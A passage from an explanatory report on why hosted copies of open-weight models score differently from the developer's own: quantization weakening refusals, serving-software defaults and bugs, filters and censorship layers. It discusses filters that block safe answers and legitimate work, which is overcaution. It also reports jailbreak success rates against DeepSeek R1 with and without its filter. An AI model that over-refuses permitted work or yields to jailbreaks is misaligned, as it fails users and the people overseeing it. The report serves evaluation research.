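Al Hakim and colleagues use the same idea with a different score, which protects weights that matter more for safety and fairness than for predicting ordinary text. Their standard setting keeps 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits, so the file averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight and loses most of the savings of 4-bit storage. With this protection, the AWQ copy of Llama 3.1 gave safe responses to 66.1 per cent of the Korean prompts and 89.1 per cent of the Arabic ones, compared with 15.2 and 31.9 per cent for the unrounded model.

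Since the protected copy contains only original and rounded weights, an improvement of more than 50 points over the original is hard to explain as preservation of the original's behavior. The mixture behaves differently from the model Meta trained, and the difference happens to improve its score on this test. The researchers checked that the copy was still generally useful, but the safety tests included no harmless requests, which could have shown whether it refused too often. When they compared their scoring with Q-resafe's on English prompts, each did better on one of the two tests of harmful requests.

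### Few weights or thin margins

One proposed explanation for lost refusals is that a model's safety training depends on a small share of its weights, so rounding errors there do disproportionate damage. Another is that the choice between refusing and complying is often close, so a small shift can reverse it.

Thin margins would explain why scores can hold while refusals fall. Suppose a model refuses a share p of harmful prompts, and rounding reverses each decision with probability f. The new refusal rate is

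p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p − f(2p − 1)

If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and quantization switches 10 per cent of its refusals to compliance and 10 per cent of its compliant responses to refusals, its refusal rate falls to 86 per cent. The rate falls because a well-behaved model has far more refusals than compliant responses, so random errors make it less safe on average. On a benchmark where the model gets half the answers right, its score would not change if the same share of right and wrong answers switched.

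But random errors can't explain Kadadekar's largest losses. Noise that pushes equally in both directions reverses a decision at most half the time, so even a model that refused everything could lose at most 50 points. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points. Rounding, a difference in setup or both must have pushed that copy consistently towards compliance.

Kadadekar looked for an internal cause in 17 versions of his models, the 16-bit originals and the AWQ and GPTQ copies. None of his four measurements could tell the hidden dangers from the other copies:

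- Neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times the rounding error of other neurons. This fits the idea that safety depends on vulnerable weights, but the extra error was as large in the copies that kept their refusals as in those that lost them.
- The "refusal direction", the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, hardly turned. Its cosine similarity to the original's was above 0.97 in every copy, where 1 means an identical direction.
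- The model's uncertainty about its first word changed no more in dangerous copies than in others.
- The match between the model's confidence and its accuracy also showed no useful difference.

The Q-resafe results also cast some doubt on the idea that only a few weights matter. When Q-resafe changed 20 per cent of the weights, attacks still succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, and it had to change about 60 per cent to work almost fully. But its scoring method may be bad at finding the right weights.

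The thin-margin explanation holds up better against these tests, partly because none of them measured margins. Uncertainty about the first word is measured over the whole vocabulary, so it can stay the same while the most probable word changes from a refusal to an agreement. The refusal direction can also keep its angle while the activity along it weakens. Prosvirnin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their 4-bit models still recognised danger while compliance words became slightly more available. With 11 quantized copies, seven of them classed as hidden dangers, Kadadekar could have detected only very large differences.

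A direct test would measure, for each harmful prompt, how much more probable refusal is than compliance in the original model, then check whether the prompts with the smallest gaps are the ones that switch after quantization. *The Vulnerability Window* ran a similar test on reward models and found that most of the decisions that changed had been close. Kadadekar suggests related experiments on the hidden dangers he identified, including one that measures the strength of the refusal direction as well as its angle.

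## Same weights, different serving software

A host that runs the flagship's exact weights can still get different results than the developer does, because the serving software determines what text the model reads, how it picks tokens and how much of its output reaches the user.

### The path of a request

A user's program sends the server a list of messages, often with sampling settings and descriptions of tools the model may call. The server handles the request in five steps, and a fault in any of them can change the result.

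1. The chat template turns the messages and tool descriptions into one text. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may carry on the user's text instead of answering it.
2. The tokenizer converts the text into tokens. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that Ollama added an extra start-of-text token even when they told it to use the prompt as it was.
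3. The model generates tokens, and the server applies its own default for any setting the request leaves out. In the vLLM version that Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested, the default output limit was 16 tokens.
4. The server looks for markers in the output to separate hidden reasoning and tool calls from the answer. If the reasoning reaches the output limit before its closing marker, there is no answer to show.
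5. The server sends back a structured reply, which the user's program includes in the conversation history with its next request. A badly formed reply can therefore affect later turns too.

*Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) points out that step 4 can make a capable model look as if it can't use tools. vLLM and SGLang recognise a tool call only if the operator chose a parser (the code that extracts calls from text) when starting the server. Ollama instead keeps a list of capabilities for each model. The study also used a fixed hint that described the tools in ordinary prose and required a strict format for calls, so it did not rely on the server's support for tools.

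### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in which several of these faults occurred together. A contributor ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 Instruct on vLLM and repeated a tool-calling test that Moonshot publishes for providers. Moonshot's own endpoint had made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests. The first vLLM run made 218.

Most of the missing calls had a single cause. When the contributor applied Moonshot's chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface, most of the failures disappeared. The template has an option that adds the marker for the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function lists by name, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore dropped it without an error message, so the prompt ended after the user's message and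 the model continued with plain text instead of a call. Moonshot fixed this by listing the option by name in the files it publishes with the weights.

Another fault appeared in conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that only calls a tool has no text, and vLLM converted the empty text into its internal format, a list with one empty item. Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it wrote the list into the prompt, brackets included, where there should have been nothing. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

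vLLM also discarded some calls that the model had written almost correctly. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2", and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by looking after the dot. The model sometimes wrote only "search:2", which made the parser fail and lose the whole call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to imitate identifiers from earlier in the conversation, which may come from another system with a different format. They recommended renaming old identifiers before the model reads them. The first two fixes had already made the problem rarer, and the contributor proposed a more tolerant parser.

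| Deployment | Tool calls attempted | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's endpoint | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's "Turbo" endpoint | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The fixes raised the number of valid calls to 78 per cent of Moonshot's figure without changing the weights. (The post's text gives 971 valid calls, slightly fewer than its table.) Anyone who downloaded the model before Moonshot updated the template still has the old one, so two copies with identical weights and the same name can behave very differently.

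### What Moonshot's endpoint adds to the weights

After the fixes, the model attempted slightly more tool calls on vLLM than on Moonshot's endpoint, but nearly a quarter of the calls on vLLM were invalid. The contributor found that the model sometimes called tools that were not available in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation history.

Moonshot's endpoint prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time. It uses constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the model can pick. If A is the set of tokens that could still lead to a call to one of the offered tools, the new probability of a token t in A is

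P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over all tokens u in A

and every other token gets a probability of zero. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to the start of a call to the missing image generator, 0.3 to a search tool and 0.1 to a calculator. The Enforcer removes the image generator and raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting call names a real tool, but it may not be the right tool for the task.

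Moonshot's record of no invalid calls is therefore partly due to the Enforcer, and is weak evidence of how often the weights alone would produce one. The endpoint also renames old identifiers automatically, a step Moonshot's engineers recommended to everyone else. Its score of 1,286 reflects both the weights and this added software. A provider could run the same weights correctly and still score lower without these two additions.

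### Five serving programs compared

Pape and colleagues measured the effect of serving software under tighter controls. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. All the models ran at 16 bits on the same type of graphics processor (GPU), with one request at a time. They applied the chat template themselves and always took the most probable token. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest score among the six programs. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

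| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B (R1) | 16.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

With a margin of five points, 13 of the 20 results would carry over between any two of the programs. The GPQA gaps look larger than they are because that test has only 198 questions, so five points is about ten questions.

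Individual answers changed more than scores did. The distilled Qwen model gave a different answer in Ollama than in Transformers on 27.4 per cent of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. Its scores in the two differed by 16.6 points.

The ranking of the models was more stable. In 19 of the 20 combinations of serving program and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in Transformers. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where the distilled model answered one more question correctly than Qwen3 4B, after answering five fewer in Transformers. Most of the models were far apart in ability, so this result does not show that serving software would preserve the order of two models whose scores differ by a point.

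Two of Ollama's defaults, the extra start-of-text token and a repetition penalty of 1.1, explain most of the largest gap. The penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, usually by dividing a positive score by 1.1 before the software converts scores into probabilities. If a repeated token scores 20 and a new one scores 19, the repeated token is 2.7 times as probable without the penalty. With the penalty, its score falls to 18.2 and it is less than half as probable as the new one. Mathematical reasoning has to repeat the same numbers and symbols, so the penalty can push a model towards a wrong number or symbol.

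Removing the extra token raised the distilled model's GSM8K score in Ollama by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Together these gains exceed the original 16.6-point gap, so the two effects must overlap. LMDeploy had also added a start-of-text token, and removing it raised its score from 73.5 to 78.2. With that correction, every program except Ollama scored between 78.2 and 78.5. Differences in the programs' arithmetic therefore contributed almost nothing to the gap.

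Differences in arithmetic had a larger effect on GPQA, but not in a consistent direction. Most of the programs use prefix caching, which stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt so the server doesn't have to recompute them. This changes the order of some additions and therefore how they round. Turning it off raised the distilled model's score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. LMDeploy broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, and making it follow the reference's rule lowered the score by 3.5 points.

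The distilled model's resistance to harmful requests also varied with the software. On JailbreakBench, a set of such requests, attacks on it succeeded 51.8 per cent of the time in vLLM, and the success rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between the best and worst programs. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all attacks in every program. Pape and colleagues did not test what caused this gap, so it may come from the same defaults that lowered the mathematics scores.

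Speed gives hosts a strong reason to use these programs anyway. Qwen3 30B generated about 12 tokens a second in Transformers and 137 in SGLang. Researchers often don't report which serving software they used. Among 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models and published no code, only 36 per cent named it.

### Default settings and sampling noise

Masoudian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the software from that of its settings. They tested three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They ran the models in vLLM, Ollama and Transformers, and used Transformers directly, through its "pipeline" interface, and through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications.

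The defaults differ widely. For Llama 3.2 1B they were:

| Setting | Transformers | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1.0 (no limit) | 0.9 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (none) | 1.0 (none) | 1.1 |
| Maximum new tokens | 20 | 16 | No limit |

For each model and benchmark, the researchers calculated the variance of the scores across the five setups, then averaged these variances. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its square root gives a typical distance from the mean in the original units. With scores from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.00074 has a square root of 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

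| Condition | Variance | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token, the same output limit | 0.00074 | 2.7 points |
| Random sampling, the same settings | 0.00112 | 3.3 points |
| Random sampling, each program's defaults | 0.00190 | 4.4 points |

On these figures, the software accounts for 39 per cent of the variance that a user sees with default settings, sampling noise for 20 per cent and the defaults for 41 per cent. These are shares of variance because standard deviations can't be added together. The paper also gives smaller standard deviations of 1.7, 1.6 and 2.6 points. It doesn't explain the mismatch, but averaging the standard deviations of the separate tests would give smaller numbers than taking the square root of their average variance.

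Most of the effect of the defaults comes from the output limit. When the researchers fixed the limit at 256 tokens and left every other setting at its default, the variance was 0.00118. It rose to 0.00190 when each program also used its own default limit. Different temperatures and penalties therefore added little on average, but cutting off answers after 16 or 20 tokens added a lot. Testers can avoid this by setting an output limit in every request.

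Some of the variance that the study attributes to the software may also come from settings. In the runs without random sampling, vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly for the Llama and Gemma models but differed by an average of 2.5 points for Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to how vLLM does its calculations. But of the three, only Qwen has a default repetition penalty of 1.1 in Transformers, and vLLM applies none. The paper does not list the penalty among the settings it fixed for these runs. If the researchers left it at its default, that would explain why only Qwen differed.

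The LangChain runs give cleaner evidence that prompt handling matters. They used the same models in the same program as the direct Transformers runs and added only a layer that formats prompts, yet Llama's scores changed by an average of 4.9 points. Gemma's changed by 0.2 points, so one model's stability in a given program is a poor guide to how another will behave there.

### Different answers from identical software

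Even with the same software and settings, a model can answer differently on another GPU or when the server is busier. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

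GPUs split long sums into parts, and how they split them depends on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

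Thinking Machines, an AI company, attributes the variation in answers to the load on the server. More simultaneous requests mean larger batches, which split the sums differently, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The company disputes the common explanation that the GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives an identical result every time. When its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

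These small differences are more likely to affect results when a model reasons at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in vLLM under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable next token. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the distilled Qwen 7B model's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 setups, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B assistant. The variation disappeared for both models when calculations used 32 bits.

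AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is about three problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the distilled model varied by only 1.0 point. FP16 keeps more digits than BF16, but the distilled Llama 8B model varied more on AIME with FP16 (6.0 points) than with BF16 (4.6 points).

Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models often have two candidates for the next token with nearly equal probabilities. In one case, a run gave "know" 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another run gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Such near-ties also make quantized copies diverge from their originals, but here the weights have not been rounded any further.

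This kind of noise threatens a published average less than a wrong default does, because it has no consistent direction. Pape and colleagues found no numerical shortcut that always raised or always lowered scores. Averaging many responses per question, as DeepSeek did with 64 on AIME, therefore removes much of the noise but would not remove the effect of a missing marker. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average of several sampled runs with error bars, or calculating at 32 bits when a tester can do only one run.

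### Faults in a developer's own service

The developer's endpoint is the usual reference deployment, but it can have faults too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. None of them involved changing the models' weights, which Anthropic doesn't release.

The most widespread was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while most got none. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

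On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on some of its servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault came from a compiler, the program that prepares the model's calculations for a particular chip. Some parts of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. It removed the workaround the following August, believing that new code had solved the problem, but this exposed a different bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model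 configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Faults that affect few requests also have little effect on the average score. If a share m of requests go to faulty servers, where scores are d points lower, the average falls by m · d. If scores are 20 points lower on the faulty servers, the average falls by 0.16 points when 0.8 per cent of requests are affected, and by 3.2 points when 16 per cent are. Most tests could not detect a 0.16-point drop, though the affected users would notice the fault. Anthropic said it had since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

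Claude customers on other companies' cloud platforms had fewer problems. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither platform. A tester who used Anthropic's own endpoint as the reference in late August could have blamed those platforms for differences that Anthropic's servers had caused.

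## Filters and system prompts that a host adds or leaves out

A host can block a request or replace an answer, so users may not see what the model writes even when the host runs the right weights in well-configured software.

A downloaded model keeps the safeguards trained into its weights, except where later distillation or quantization has damaged them. It does not include the filters that a host runs around the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, sorts these filters into safeguard language models, programmable guardrails and other machine-learning classifiers. A host can also use a list of forbidden words.

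The host writes the system prompt, but the prompt works only as far as the model follows it, which depends on training. A system prompt is also harder to detect from outside than a filter, because a refusal it causes reads like any other refusal, while a filter often returns an error code or a stock message.

### DeepSeek's risk control system

DeepSeek calls the filter on its official R1 service a risk control system. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's request with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the request and R1's answer to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 explains whether the answer breaks any of the standards and lists any it breaks, and the system then decides whether to retract the exchange. The system does not review answers to requests that contain none of the keywords,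 even if the answers are harmful.

For some safety tests, the R1 paper also gives a score in brackets for the "pure model", without risk control. The clearest case is HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, on which a higher score means safer responses.

| Model | With the company's filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 89.3 | 35.0 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 96.3 | 58.0 |
| V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
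| OpenAI o1 | 84.0 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | – |

R1 scores higher than all four models from other companies when its filter is on, but less than half as much as the lowest-scoring of them when it is off. The other models' scores include the effect of whatever filters their companies use, so R1's unfiltered score of 35.0 is not directly comparable with them.

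Part of R1's low HarmBench score comes from copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. R1 wrote out the lyrics to "What a Wonderful World" when it should have declined. DeepSeek says that R1 did consistently well on questions about other kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy. The paper does not give a score without the copyright questions, so the size of their effect is unclear.

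Hiding the reasoning raises the unfiltered score by 23 points, apparently because the grader found something unsafe in R1's reasoning but not in its final answer. A host can keep such reasoning from users by showing them only the answer.

R1's average over six safety benchmarks falls only from 95.0 to 85.9 without the filter, which makes the filter look less important than it is. Recalculating the averages from the paper's figures shows that the whole difference comes from HarmBench. The other five benchmarks have a single score each, used in both averages. DeepSeek took four of those five scores from an independent evaluation platform, so the 85.9 is not an average of six tests that DeepSeek ran with its filter off.

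### Direct questions and jailbreaks

DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 kinds of risk. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and rejections. Rejections include R1's own refusals and the filter's. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreak instructions drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. The last column below is 100 minus the other two.

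| Test of R1 | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Direct questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The filter cut unsafe answers by 66 per cent on direct questions and 95 per cent on jailbreaks. It probably does better on jailbreaks because their long instructions contain more words that can match the keyword list, and because the first of V3's 11 standards is a warning about manipulation. As a result, the filtered service looks safer on jailbreaks than on direct questions, while the weights alone are more than three times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a jailbreak as to a direct question.

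The downloaded weights gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of these jailbreaks, 20 times the rate of DeepSeek's own service. Applying one version's result to the other would therefore misstate the risk by a factor of 20, too low for the download or too high for the service. One rate cannot be calculated from the other, because the filter's effect differed so much between the two sets of questions.

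In its summary, DeepSeek sometimes fails to distinguish R1's results with the filter from its results without it. DeepSeek says that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, which is true of the filtered service, where 6.6 per cent of answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9 per cent were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek also rates R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where 22.0 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were unsafe, but under jailbreaks GPT-4o's rate was 30.4 per cent and unfiltered R1's was 85.9 per cent.

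DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service add a similar risk control system. It publishes the review prompt for them to adapt but describes the keyword list only in general terms. A host that follows the advice will therefore have a different filter from DeepSeek's, and will need to test that filter to find out how much it catches.

### How to score a blocked request

The filter also blocked some safe answers. On direct questions, rejections rose by 21.7 points, of which 16.7 replaced unsafe answers and 5.0 replaced safe ones. V3's share of safe answers also fell by 5.0 points when DeepSeek added the filter.

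Whether the filter improves the overall result depends on how rejections are scored, and the R1 paper scores them in three ways. On the public benchmarks, a blocked request counts as a safe response. In the table above, rejections are a separate category. In a test across 50 languages, a safe answer earns five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. In that test, the filter raised R1's score from 74.2 to 85.9 per cent, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3 per cent.

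On the same scale, the scores for the direct questions above are 69.2 + 0.8 × 5.6 = 73.7 without the filter and 64.2 + 0.8 × 27.3 = 86.0 with it. If rejections earned no credit, the filter would lower the score from 69.2 to 64.2. Giving no credit would be harsh when the filter rejects a request for a bomb recipe, but reasonable when it rejects a question that deserved an answer. A test made up only of risky questions can't show how often the filter blocks ordinary ones.

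### Political censorship in the app and in the model

A week after R1's release, Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek's chatbot typing out paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, then replacing them with a stock message suggesting another topic. This looks like a filter, because the model had already written an answer when the service withdrew it. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in small distilled versions running on a user's own computer.

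DeepSeek R1 is censored even when run locally, but its distilled models, which are the ones most people can run at home, show little or no censorship. Some people concluded that only the app was censored. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025), for example, says that censorship "appears not to be present when the model is run locally".

*R1dacted* tested R1 on 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics, and classified a response as censored if it skipped the reasoning and then either refused or gave a stock answer praising China. In 86 of the 96 topics, R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions. The behaviour persists when people run the model privately, so it comes from the weights. In a larger collection of 10,030 censored prompts, 97.3 per cent of the responses were stock answers and only 2.7 per cent were refusals, so a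 test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of R1's political censorship. The six distilled models censored at most 0.3 per cent of the same prompts.

The app's filter is a separate layer, and Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found where it acts in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server, which revealed text that the screen never showed or showed only briefly. DeepSeek's chatbot, which they tested with V3 and not R1, blocked questions before the model began to answer, after a web search, and while the model was writing the answer. The R1 paper describes risk control as a review after each round, which covers only part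 of this filtering.

| Chatbot | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

Each of the 240 questions went to DeepSeek five times, and the service blocked 230 of the 1,200 attempts, or 19 per cent. Blocks at the input stage were the same every time. Blocks during the answer varied between attempts, because they depend on which words the model writes. Across all five chatbots, only 29 of the 349 questions that were ever blocked during the answer were blocked that way on all five attempts, so a tester may get a different result by asking the same question again.

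More than 60 per cent of DeepSeek's blocks came during the answer, and the cut-off answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. The model had therefore answered most of the question before the user saw a refusal. DeepSeek blocked one of these questions, "Who is the leader of China?", in at least four of five attempts in every language, probably because a correct answer has to name Xi Jinping. Someone who used the chatbot to measure what V3 refuses would have counted these blocks as refusals by the model.

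### Censorship through an API or another company's servers

Developers who use DeepSeek's API get another combination. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 requests produced no answer. Four of these returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which clearly came from a filter, and eight came back empty. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning was on topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither problem occurred with the 20 uncontroversial comparison topics.

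R1 could have produced those 72 evasive answers without a filter, if it had learned to reason about a subject and then avoid it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some covert filtering may happen between the reasoning and the answer, partly because R1's answers differed from those V3 wrote when given R1's reasoning. But R1 and V3 are different models, so their answers would differ even without a filter.

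The API results show much less censorship than those in *R1dacted*, where R1 usually skipped its reasoning altogether. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier study's use of distilled models, which they say may have had stricter moderation, but the high rates were for R1 itself and the distilled models had almost no censorship. The gap may be better explained by the questions, since Qiu and colleagues included subjects such as technology and the environment, where they found no censorship. Their keyword measure would also miss a stock answer that repeats the topic's name. DeepSeek's endpoint may also have made R1 start with its reasoning, as the company advises others to do.

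When another company hosts a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's filter should in principle be gone, while the model's own censorship remains. A direct test would keep the weights fixed and change only the host. Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right About Chinese AI Models* compared DeepSeek and Qwen models on a laptop, on their makers' own clouds and on the provider Nebius. The laptop version of DeepSeek was almost certainly a distilled model, so any difference between it and the hosted versions could come from the weights as well as the host.

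Cloud platforms may also add their own filters, and there seems to be little published evidence of how the default settings affect open-weight models. *R1dacted* sent its 10,030 prompts to V3 on Microsoft's Azure, where 12.92 per cent of the responses were stock answers favourable to China and 0.48 per cent were refusals. Microsoft had no reason to write the stock answers, so they must have come from the model. Azure's filter could have caused some or all of the refusals, which came to about 48 prompts. But the researchers had already removed prompts that other models classed as harmful, so a filter for harmful content had little to catch, and the test doesn't show how Azure's filter would change a score on HarmBench.

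### Effects on capability scores

A filter changes a capability score only when it blocks questions that the model would have answered correctly. If it blocks a share b of the test questions, and the model's average score on those questions would have been a, then

change in score = −b · a

On a mathematics test, b is close to zero because the questions contain nothing that resembles a risk, so removing the filter doesn't change the score. Every question on a safeguard test is meant to trigger a refusal, so removing the filter can affect all of them. A host can therefore match DeepSeek's published mathematics scores exactly while lacking most of the protection reflected in the filtered safety scores.

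A filter lowers capability scores when it blocks ordinary test questions that look dangerous. If a filter blocked ten of the 198 questions on GPQA because they mentioned toxins or explosives, R1's average score of 71.5 per cent would drop by about 10/198 × 71.5 = 3.6 points, although the model would know just as much science. The R1 paper compares results with and without risk control only for safety tests, so the size of this effect on DeepSeek's service is unknown. DeepSeek's standards could affect some legitimate work, since they rule out predicting a stock market crash in the next six months and any guidance on using the dark web.

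The effect is largest for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help to break into a computer system. DeepSeek's standards forbid advice on hacking, so b could be close to 1 and the score close to zero, whatever the model can do. A low score through the filtered service would then be weak evidence of what someone could do with the downloaded weights, and government testers have to decide which safeguards to leave on for each test. A company that wants to know what its customers could get out of a filtered service has to test it with the filter running, because the bare model's score is an upper estimate.

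## Comparing commercial providers: Moonshot's vendor verifier and later measurements

Customers who buy access to an open-weight model can see the provider's price and measure its speed, but they usually can't see its chat template, parser or default settings. Moonshot AI released an open-source test, the K2 Vendor Verifier, after noticing that Kimi K2's performance varied between providers and that customers had no easy way to check this. In its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company says it wants people to choose providers by performance, not just by cost and speed.

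### Two measures of tool use

The verifier tests tool calls, because an agent makes many of them in a row and its errors compound. It sends a provider a fixed set of requests that Moonshot's own endpoint has already answered, then compares the two sets of responses. Each request contains a conversation and descriptions of the tools the model may call.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the test for an evaluation toolkit. It contains 2,000 requests for K2 Thinking, half of Moonshot's full set, and records whether Moonshot's endpoint called a tool for each. In one request, a user shares text from screenshots of a shopping app and chats about a picture, and the model can use a search tool and a tool that fetches web pages. Moonshot's endpoint answered without calling either tool, though a model could reasonably have searched.

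Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Let aᵢ be 1 if Moonshot's endpoint called a tool on request i and 0 if it didn't, and let bᵢ be the same for the provider. The similarity is the F1 score

F1 = 2 · Σ aᵢbᵢ / (Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢ), summed over all requests i

The numerator counts the requests on which both endpoints called a tool, and the two sums in the denominator count each endpoint's calls. The score is 1 if the endpoints called tools on exactly the same requests and 0 if they never called a tool on the same request. Requests on which neither called a tool don't affect the score, so a provider can't raise it by handling ordinary chat well.

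Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's tool calls whose arguments match the form required by the tool's description. The search tool in the example needs a list of queries, so a call without one fails. A call in the right form passes even if its queries are pointless.

A tester needs both schema accuracy and trigger similarity. In the vLLM debugging case described earlier, schema accuracy fell from 88 per cent in the first, badly broken run to 76 per cent after the repairs. Trigger similarity would have revealed the problem in the first run. The run's F1 could not have exceeded 2 · 248 / (248 + 1,286), or 32 per cent, even if all 248 of its calls had coincided with some of the 1,286 that Moonshot's endpoint made.

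### The score a faithful copy can expect

A provider that copied Moonshot's deployment perfectly would still not reach an F1 of 100 per cent, because sampling can lead the model to call a tool in one run but not in the next.

Suppose the model calls a tool on request i with probability pᵢ. Two independent runs both call a tool on that request with probability pᵢ². Across a large set of requests, each run makes about Σpᵢ calls, and about Σpᵢ² of them coincide, so

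F1 ≈ 2 · Σpᵢ² / (Σpᵢ + Σpᵢ) = Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

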